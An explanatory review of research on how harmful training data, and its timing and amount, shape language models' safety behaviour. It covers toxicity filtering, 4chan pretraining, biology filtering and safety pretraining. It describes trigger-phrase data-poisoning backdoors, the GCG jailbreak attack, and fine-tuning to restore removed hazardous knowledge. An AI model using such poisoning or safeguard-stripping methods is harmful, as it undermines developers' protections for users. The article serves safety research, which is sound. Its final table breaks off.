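# Does the timing of harmful training data affect how robust a language model's values are?

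## What does it mean to ask when a model saw harmful data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, an algorithm processes a huge collection of documents in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers choose both the documents and their order. Some of the text is harmful, such as abuse from web forums or instructions for making weapons. A developer who keeps such text, or cannot find all of it, can still decide when the model is trained on it. Most experiments on this choice date from 2025 and 2026, and researchers do not yet agree on what counts as harmful, what counts as early, or what to measure afterwards.

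### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models, the largest of which was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and four of the others on about 22 trillion. Midtraining followed, with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selected material such as long documents, code and records of AI agents at work. These two stages produce a base model, which continues text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. For the largest K2 model, post-training consisted of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and the successful ones are reinforced, and then supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

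Experiments on harmful data run at a fraction of this scale. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens for pretraining, 50 billion for midtraining and about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A fourth stage begins after release, when users train the model further on their own data. Even harmless data, such as a set of mathematics problems, may weaken the model's safety behaviour, a risk called benign fine-tuning.

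The boundaries between training stages are not clearly defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that is shorter than the first and longer than the second. Other researchers use the word for the final cooldown of pretraining, or call that cooldown annealing. "Late in pretraining" in one paper and "midtraining" in another can therefore refer to the same part of training.

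The stages also differ in learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move in response to each batch. In a common schedule, explained in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the rate climbs from zero to a peak, stays there, and then falls in a straight line back to zero. In the older cosine schedule, the rate starts to fall much sooner and follows a smooth curve. The rate can rise more than once across a whole pipeline. K2-Horizon's larger models finished pretraining at the peak rate, and midtraining then warmed the rate up to that peak again before lowering it to a tenth of the peak. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of midtraining, totaling 1.26 trillion tokens, in which the rate stays constant after warm-up and falls to zero only in the third stage.

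Fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate than pretraining, but how much lower varies widely. The peak rate for K2's 7-billion-parameter model was 3 × 10⁻⁴. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a rate six hundred times lower, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for safety training of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers deliberately kept the rate small so they could follow the change in fine steps. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model of the same size at 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the rate used in the safety training.

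There are reasons to expect the same document to have different effects at different stages of training. In pretraining, the network is still forming its basic representations, and trillions of other tokens follow the document. In midtraining, the surrounding data is narrower and much less of it follows. Post-training uses little data, but its examples have the form of the conversations that the finished assistant will have. Any training data a user adds after release comes last, with no later safety training by the developer to correct its effects.

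### Five kinds of harmful data

"Harmful data" covers very different kinds of material. The most obvious kind is toxic text, meaning insults, slurs and threats. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) took toxic text from the anonymous forum 4chan and compared it with C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They used the definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a tool that scores comments.

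Hazardous knowledge need not be offensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied text on dual-use biology, much of which could appear in a virology journal. To measure what a model had learned, they used multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves, such as questions about the attributes a bioterrorist agent must have to be effective.

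A demonstration of harmful compliance pairs a harmful request with an answer that grants it. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 requests, each with a safe answer and a compliant one, so that the same prompts could serve for both harmful training and safety training.

Texts about misbehaving AI include news articles, research papers, film plots and lectures. They describe AI systems deceiving people or grabbing power, but don't demonstrate that behaviour in the first person. The worry is that a model later given the role of "an AI assistant" will draw on these descriptions in how it acts. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it in a given role.

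Planted examples are training data that an attacker adds to teach a model a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. Souly and colleagues built one type by taking the opening of an ordinary document, adding the trigger, and following it with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns from these documents writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish. This behaviour is so specific that it is easy to measure at any point in training, but producing gibberish after a phrase is very different from having a value.

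### What the studies measure

In this literature, a model's "values" are measured tendencies, and no experiment establishes that a model has inner commitments. Tice and colleagues presented 4,174 scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action, and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned one (the misalignment rate). They say their metric captures "propensities rather than execution". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used moral dilemmas. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them, which counts as a choice for truthfulness, or keep the drug available to patients, which counts as a choice for care. The researchers used many such choices to rank sixteen values. The ranking summarises which options the model gives higher probability to, and it may not predict what the same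 model would do with real tools in a long task.

Timing studies measure four outcomes. Tests of this sort measure the first, unprompted behaviour, which is what the model does when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. For toxic data, the corresponding test measures how much abuse appears in the model's ordinary continuations.

A model can be good at recognising abuse and still produce it. To test whether a model can detect toxic text, researchers can ask it directly or use a linear probe. For a probe, they feed the model texts that people have already labelled, record its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output), and fit a simple classifier to them. Li and colleagues did this for every attention head in their model (heads are small parallel units inside each layer), using four fifths of 8,960 texts to fit the classifier and the rest to test it. High accuracy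 shows that the information is present in the activations and easy to extract, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

The third outcome is resistance to adversarial prompts. An attacker looks for wording that gets past the model's refusals, without changing its parameters. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, and it depends heavily on the scoring. Minder and colleagues sampled five answers to most of their attacks and counted a success if any answer was harmful. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, averaged over five samples, which gives a lower rate for the same model. Rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and the informative comparisons are between rates within one paper.

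Last comes resistance to further training. Here the parameters do change, either through benign fine-tuning or through harmful re-exposure, in which a safety-trained model receives new demonstrations of harmful compliance. Yang and colleagues give this a precise form. Let R(M) be the attack success rate of model M, and let M<sub>q</sub> be the same model after training on q harmful examples. The gain from re-exposure is

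G(M, q) = R(M<sub>q</sub>) − R(M).

Subtracting R(M) matters because a model that already complied more often at the start would otherwise look more fragile than it is. We can compare two training histories by subtracting one model's gain from the other's at the same q. The test has a different meaning for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text to find out how much training it takes to teach them knowledge they lack, whereas a test of refusals measures how little training it takes to bring out an ability the model already has.

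### Five variables that move together

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers have to keep several other things constant, including the total amount of harmful data, measured either as a count or as a share of the corpus. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added toxic text until it made up a quarter of the mixture, so that no effect could come from a loss of clean data. But this lengthened the training run from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

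In a training run of fixed length, the position of a block of harmful data determines its distance from the end. For example, a block that starts at token 100 billion of 600 billion is followed by 500 billion tokens, minus its own length. If moving the block changes the result, the cause could be the state of the network at exposure (position), the amount of later training that wears the effect away (distance), or both. Researchers can separate these causes only by comparing runs of different lengths or adding clean training after the block.

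Another variable is the order of harmful data relative to safety data. Yang and colleagues compared models that received harmful demonstrations and then safety training with models that received only the safety training. This isolates the effect of earlier harmful training, but the groups also differ in the amount of harmful data, since one received 1,000 harmful examples and the other received none. The fifth variable is the learning rate at the moment of exposure. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), a study of mathematical text, reports that data introduced earlier can produce larger updates while the rate is high, but is also followed by more training, which may weaken its effect.

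Few designs separate all five. Sam and colleagues varied when safety interventions (changes to the pretraining data meant to make a model safer) begin, and they acknowledge that a later start also means fewer tokens of safety material. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, the models that saw synthetic AI stories throughout received about 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and another 500 million in midtraining, whereas the late-only models received just the 500 million. Minder and colleagues came closer to matching the data across conditions, adding the same reflections either throughout pretraining or only in its last phase. Such designs are rare largely because they require so much computation. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on high-end H100 chips, so a full grid of amounts, positions and schedules is more than most groups can run.

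### Ten billion tokens in a run of 600 billion

Suppose a developer has 10 billion harmful tokens to include in a 600-billion-token training run, and can place them first, last or evenly throughout. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) ran a similar experiment with harmless data. They tested a block of 5 billion tokens, rich in computer code, in each of ten positions in a 50-billion-token run.

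They also supply a way to estimate what a move does. Under AdamW, the usual training algorithm, every step shrinks the existing parameters slightly (weight decay) and then adds an update. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all past updates, and the update from step i carries the weight

c<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub>λ × (1 − η<sub>i+1</sub>λ) × (1 − η<sub>i+2</sub>λ) × … × (1 − η<sub>T</sub>λ),

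where η<sub>i</sub> is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the decay and T is the last step. The first factor favours data that arrives while the rate is high. The remaining factors discount it for every step that follows.

The weights below are for a hypothetical run that holds its peak learning rate for 540 billion tokens and then lowers it to zero over the last 60 billion. Its peak rate, decay strength and number of steps multiply to 5, close to the 4.6 implied by the published pretraining settings of the largest K2 model. The calculation ignores the warm-up, and a fourth placement is included for comparison.

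| Placement of the harmful block | Clean tokens still to come | Learning rate at exposure | Harmful share of each batch | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 billion | 590 billion | peak | 100% | about 0.08% |
| Just before the rate falls | 60 billion | peak | 100% | about 6% |
| Last 10 billion | none | a sixth of the peak, falling to zero | 100% | about 0.7% |
| Spread evenly | varies from 590 billion to none | whole schedule | 1.7% | about 1.7% |

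By this measure, the last block carries about nine times the weight of the first. It still carries less than half the weight of the evenly spread data, because it arrives when the learning rate is close to zero. If the learning rate stayed constant to the end, the last block would carry by far the most weight. A comparison of "first" with "last" therefore depends on the learning rate schedule.

Moving a block of harmful data changes more than its date. A block at the start trains a network with random parameters, which must learn spelling and grammar from 4chan or from virology papers, whereas a block at the end trains a fluent one. Concentrated data fills whole batches, while spread data makes up only one token in sixty. Any refusal examples in the corpus come after a block at the start but before a block at the end, so moving the block also reverses the order of harmful and safety data.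 A block at the end also comes right before post-training. Spreading the data evenly combines the earliest first exposure with the latest final exposure, so it isn't a midpoint between the two blocks. *Fresh in memory* (2025) shows how to separate first and final exposure. After six rounds of fine-tuning on different datasets, the researchers repeated one of the six as a seventh round, which changes when the model last saw that data but not when it first saw it.

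A careful experimenter would add three controls: a harmless but equally unusual block of data in each position, a repeat of the experiment at a constant learning rate, and a version in which clean training continues after the last block.

### Two opposing intuitions

One intuition is that the earliest training data has the deepest effect. Minder and colleagues appeal to path dependence, the idea that what a model learns first shapes how it learns everything after. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) define a related effect, primacy bias, as the extent to which early data impairs later learning. They connect it with loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn as training goes on. Some researchers go further and borrow from developmental biology the idea of a critical period, an early window whose effects later experience cannot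 undo. However, early data could make later data harder to learn without the early behaviour itself surviving.

The opposing intuition is that late exposure matters most. Networks overwrite what later training doesn't repeat, and the weighted sum above gives the first block almost no weight. Bergsma and colleagues add that an early update can lose even that small influence, because the parameters have since moved to a place where it no longer helps. But the sum treats the later updates as given, and the early block may have changed them. People who think early exposure matters most have this indirect effect in mind.

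The two views lead to different predictions about the 10-billion-token block. Suppose that, after the same safety training, the first-block model and the last-block model refuse harmful requests equally often, and both are then briefly trained on harmful data again. If early exposure has the most lasting effect, the first-block model should start complying again sooner. If late exposure matters most, the last-block model should start complying first, and the first-block model should take about as long as a model that never saw the block.

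## What does harmful pretraining data do to a model, timing aside?

The effect of harmful pretraining data depends on the kind of data. Including some toxic language made models easier to detoxify afterwards, whereas removing hazardous biology text made models much harder to retrain for misuse. Experiments that change when a model sees harmful text are hard to interpret without knowing what that text does regardless of timing.

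### Filtering toxic web pages

Developers have long removed toxic pages from web text before training on it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this practice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on a different version of the data. They scored every document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API and removed those above a chosen threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest scores.

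The researchers then tested each model in two ways. To measure toxic output, they had the model continue prompts that tend to draw out abuse, and scored the continuations. To measure how well it could recognise offensive text, they fine-tuned it on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

| Filter applied to C4 | Share of data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
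|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores above 0.95 removed | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it also made the model worse at recognising abuse. On the recognition test where the unfiltered model scored lowest, filtering reduced the score from 84.2 to 75.6. All the models had received the same task-specific fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not make up for the data removed from pretraining.

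Some of this loss could come from training on less text. The strictest filter discarded 39% of the corpus, including much that few readers would call toxic. But the inverse filter also shrank the corpus, and recognition improved, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

In both corpora that Longpre and colleagues examined, toxic documents were longer than average and scored higher for text quality, perhaps because books contain both strong language and well-edited prose. An experiment that moves or removes toxic documents therefore also moves or removes long, well-written text.

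Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers who can reduce toxic output later by other means should use pretraining to improve the model's ability to recognize toxic text. They did not test whether a model with better recognition is easier to detoxify.

### Entanglement

Li and colleagues studied that question, starting from a hypothesis about how networks store concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a network's activation space, so that activations further along the toxicity direction go with more toxic text. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

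To measure the overlap for a single concept, the researchers defined its entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other:

E<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>|,

where each v is a direction of length one. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. The absolute value is there because two opposite directions interfere with each other just as much as two identical ones.

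When concepts are entangled, suppressing one by editing activations can also affect the others. Suppose a developer shifts the activations 10 units away from toxicity. If a harmless concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with toxicity, the activations also move 8 units away from that concept, and the model may write worse about it. At a similarity of 0.4, they move only 4 units away.

There is a limit to how far a network can avoid such overlaps. If N directions share M dimensions, the largest entanglement among them is at least

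√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, and three lines at 60 degrees to one another reach it. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Reaching it would require every pair to overlap equally, which is impossible for 12 lines in four dimensions, so the true minimum is a little higher.

Li and colleagues built a toy version of this case. They generated training data from three simple random processes, each with four distinct sequences, for 12 features in total, and trained small transformers whose internal state was only four numbers wide. They then reduced the share of data from one process, training ten networks on each mixture. Features with a normal share of the data had an average entanglement of about 0.8, far above the theoretical minimum. The rare process's features were more entangled, and their entanglement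 fell towards 0.8 as their share of the data grew.

A corpus like C4 contains little toxic text, so a model trained on it may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with those of more common concepts. If so, adding toxic text to pretraining should give toxicity a more distinct direction and make it easier to suppress.

### Models pretrained on 4chan

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained two models on each of six data mixtures, which ranged from 0% to 25% 4chan text in steps of five percentage points.

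The linear probes described earlier were slightly more accurate on average with the 25% mixture than with the clean one, by an estimated 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. The more useful change was that more attention heads separated toxic from harmless text with high accuracy. The researchers also checked the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan data, compared with 6 in the clean model.

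These results fit the hypothesis but don't quite test it, because the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy networks. Probe accuracy shows how well a direction separates toxic text from other text, but a direction can do that well and still overlap with unrelated concepts.

To test whether the models were easier to control, Li and colleagues mainly used inference-time intervention, or steering, which leaves the parameters unchanged. They picked the 30 heads, out of 384, with the most accurate probes and shifted the activations of those heads away from toxicity while the model was writing, using three strengths of shift. Steering too hard damages the model's language, so they also tracked its loss on ordinary web text. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. A rise of 0.25 means the model gives the correct token about 22% less probability on average.

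They compared steering with a prompt that asks for respectful output, and with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on general instruction data. They tested the methods on two sets of 3,000 prompts. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic endings. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

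| Method | Clean data: Toxigen | Clean data: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
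| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without any intervention, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both tests. But with every intervention in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same intervention.

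However, comparing the models at the same steering strength is not quite fair, because strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 and the 4chan model's by 0.61. It is fairer to compare them at similar losses. On Toxigen, the 4chan model then has a large advantage, scoring 8.19 with medium steering at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 19.82 with strong steering at a loss of 2.88. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model had no advantage at these settings, scoring 14.28 to the clean model's 13.33. With gentler steering it had an advantage there too, though a smaller one than on Toxigen. It scored about 20 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached that score at a loss of 2.72.

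The extra damage from strong steering also fits poorly with the entanglement explanation. If toxicity had a more separate direction in the 4chan model, steering against it should have disturbed other abilities less. Perhaps the same strength setting produces a larger shift in that model, but the published results don't show whether it does.

DPO gives cleaner evidence because it changed the loss of the two models by almost the same amount. The clean model hardly improved under DPO, while the 4chan model's score fell from 49.50 to 27.45 on Toxigen and from 46.08 to 13.02 on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it was less than half the clean model's score. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models were only about two points apart on either test. So the benefit of toxic pretraining varies a lot with the method that follows it.

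Adding toxic data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, results were best at 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and worse at 20%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment, and they do not offer 10% as a general rule.

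The researchers also compared their approach with labelling each pretraining text by how toxic it is. A model trained with plain-language labels, then prompted with the label for harmless text, scored 18.99 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.73, both better than the clean model with strong steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts it scored 30.09, hardly better than the clean model with no intervention.

### Resistance to adversarial prompts

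Li and colleagues ran one test of adversarial elicitation, using GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates dropped to 46% and 38.5%.

This is weak evidence that toxic pretraining makes a model more robust. Of the 200 requests in the test, the two steered models complied with 92 and 77, a difference that could plausibly arise by chance. Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to produce a usable harmful answer for that reason alone. The unsteered rates suggest that the toxic data gave no protection by itself.

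The researchers never varied when the 4chan text appeared in training, so the results don't show whether early or late exposure matters. Total training tokens also rose with the toxic share, and the researchers compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. They also had no control trained on harmless forum posts. 4chan differs from C4 in format and slang as well as in toxicity, so training on short, informal messages might account for some of the gain.

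### Filtering hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model that never learned dangerous biology would still lack that knowledge after someone tried to teach it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and change their parameters.

Their filter starts from a list of 6,178 technical terms that are common in papers on dangerous pathogens. The strict version deletes every document that contains at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. In tests on labelled documents, the term list caught about 98% of the hazardous ones, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The lenient version runs the flagged documents through a classifier and keeps those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed in midtraining to 4.96%.

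The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They repeated a little of the remaining text to replace what filtering had removed, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of data. The next table shows results for every combination of filters. Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the test without visible options, the prompt didn't list the four possible answers, and the researchers checked which one the model gave the highest probability.

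| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Lenient | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Lenient | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

All four filtered models fell to about chance when they could not see the answer options, and they lost at most two points on general knowledge. In the two mixed rows, which matter most for the question of timing, swapping the strict and lenient filters between the stages changed the average of the two biology scores by only 0.6 points.

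That tells us little about which stage matters more, because every fully trained model that was filtered had some filter in both pretraining and midtraining. O'Brien and colleagues released the unfiltered model from the end of pretraining. Another group could put it through filtered midtraining and measure how much hazardous knowledge remains after 50 billion tokens without reinforcement.

In the most important test, the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 steps. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one comparison. The researchers estimate that the filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with only post-training safeguards.

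After benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the models with circuit breaking also quickly regained their biological knowledge, while the filtered models showed no gain. This makes sense if circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the parameters, because training on Wikipedia can uncover that knowledge but can't teach virology that the model never learned.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped in that situation, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to midtraining to try to mislead the model. This had no clear benefit over filtering, and the models' scores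 rose on some tests of hazardous biology.

### Later tests of filtering

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment as of December 2026, but other groups have extended the work on filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents.

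The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the compute. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found token filtering ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

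*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported a less favourable result. It also used medicine as the target, removing the most medical fifth of the corpus and training models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. At a billion parameters, training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to bring a filtered model to the same loss on such papers as an unfiltered one.

That seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Loss on medical papers depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering questions about viruses requires specific facts. The unfiltered models of Glarou and Jaggi were also small and briefly trained, so their performance was easier to match. Still, the result shows that the amount of data needed to overcome "resistance to fine-tuning"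 can vary greatly with the measure, and that a filtered model may learn a subject's vocabulary and style almost at once.

Glarou and Jaggi got much more resistance by adding active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. This raised the number of tokens required at a billion parameters from 100,000 to 2.09 million. They also tried RMU, which pushes a model's activations on medical text towards a random vector, on the finished filtered model. That raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens.

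Their small test of timing held the number of suppression steps constant. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made medical knowledge harder to restore than starting at the beginning. In models of 521 million parameters, the early start kept about 85% of that benefit and did less harm to biology and general knowledge. The researchers suggest that a network early in training has not yet separated medical concepts from related ones, so early suppression damages both.

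All filtering has a practical weakness, which is that someone has to identify the harmful text first. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at scale as the critical difficulty. It also discusses methods that confine unwanted knowledge to particular parameters during training so that developers can delete it afterwards. These methods can work even when many harmful documents are missed, because knowledge from unlabelled documents tends to end up in the same parameters as knowledge from labelled ones.

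### Behaviour and knowledge

Toxic data seems to help while hazardous data seems to hurt, and both findings can be correct. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the benefit of bad data applies to propensities, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests, which a model can show without precise information. The benefit would not extend to knowledge, which consists of particular facts found in a small part of the corpus.

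The results of the two experiments fit this account. Li and colleagues trained a model on C4 alone, and it still scored 41.40 for toxicity on Toxigen. Insults use common words and simple grammar, so a model can produce them after very little exposure, and filtering mostly removes the examples that would help it recognise them. The biology models, by contrast, fell to chance on questions about facts they had never seen, because a model can't work out from general English which mutations appeared in a particular strain of influenza.

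The protections also work differently. Steering needs a clear toxicity direction to push against, and DPO presumably benefits from one too. A model ignorant of virology has nothing to suppress, so the biology filter doesn't need such a direction. By this reasoning, pretraining only on text rated safe, or adding texts about misaligned AI, should act more like changing the toxic data than like the biology filter, because these interventions concern behaviour rather than knowledge.

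O'Brien and colleagues tested their proposal on two instruction-trained models of 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. They tried to make both models comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked nearly as well on the filtered model as on the other. A prompt full of examples of compliance worked considerably better on the filtered model. This is what the proposal predicts, but the evidence comes from a single pair of small models.

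*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes attempts to remove toxicity after training. An approach similar to RMU, a method designed to remove knowledge, worked poorly on toxicity. The paper's explanation is that toxicity is spread across many layers. It also cites earlier findings that DPO leaves a model's toxic components in place and routes activations around them. If that is right, a detoxified model keeps its ability to be toxic, and later training might bring the toxicity back.

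However, a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject without knowing much about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and those with token filtering learned this better than the unfiltered ones. Recognising a medical question evidently takes much less knowledge than answering it. Recognising abuse may be harder, since the same word can be an insult in one sentence and harmless in another. So the case for toxic pretraining data probably depends on how hard the harmful category is to recognise, and it may not apply to every kind of harmful behaviour.

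These effects of amount are large enough to be mistaken for effects of timing. In Li and colleagues' DPO results, raising the 4chan share from 5% to 10% lowered the Toxigen score by more than six points, and raising it from 15% to 20% increased the score again. Two groups of models that saw slightly different amounts of toxic text could therefore score differently, in either direction, even if they saw it at the same point in training.

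Li and colleagues also did not run the test that matters most for robustness, which is to fine-tune the detoxified models on toxic text and see which becomes toxic again first. They showed that a model with toxic data in its pretraining is easier to detoxify, but a model with a well-developed concept of toxicity might also be easier to make more toxic.

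## At what point in pretraining should safety material start?

Sam and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment on start times. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were usually those for which safety material was introduced between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining, after an initial phase of clean text. But the models also differed in how much safety material they received, and in an older comparison, starting at the first token seemed to work better.

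### Feedback from the start or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding toxic text, avoiding leaks of personal information such as phone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. They used automated scorers instead of human judges. For toxicity, a classifier rated every sentence in the training data.

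Of the five methods tested, conditional training gave the best results overall. It places a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on the score of the text that follows. The model still learns from toxic sentences, but as text that follows the "bad" marker. Users then start every generation with the "good" marker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the model's unprompted text was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training.

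To test timing, the researchers took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and switched them to conditional training for the remainder, keeping the data in the same order. The model trained with markers throughout leaked 0.0013 items of personal information per character of text, compared with 0.0018 for markers in the last half and 0.0023 for markers in the last tenth. The late-start models were also easier to attack. Another language model wrote prompts meant to draw out personal information, building each round on the prompts that had worked best. It needed ten rounds to make the model with markers throughout leak as much as a late-start model did after one.

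But the late-start models had received only a half or a tenth as much feedback. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback". Scores also kept improving until the end of the run under conditional training, so less of this training would have produced a worse score regardless of timing. A fairer comparison would be between the model that switched at 50%, measured at the end of its run, and the model trained with feedback from the start, measured at its halfway point, when each had received 1.66 billion tokens of feedback.

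A low learning rate probably doesn't explain the late-start models' poor results, because the researchers restarted the schedule at the switch and tuned the rate separately for each run. But these models learned to imitate unmarked toxic text in their first phase and then had to unlearn that habit, which the model trained with markers throughout never acquired.

### Turning harmful web pages into safety material

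In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to models with 1.7 billion parameters and added methods other than markers. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and handled each page according to its score.

A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context about why the subject is sensitive. For instance, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Pages scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely refuses and explains why. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, so the lesson would also appear outside conversations.

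All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and afterwards complied with few harmful requests. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
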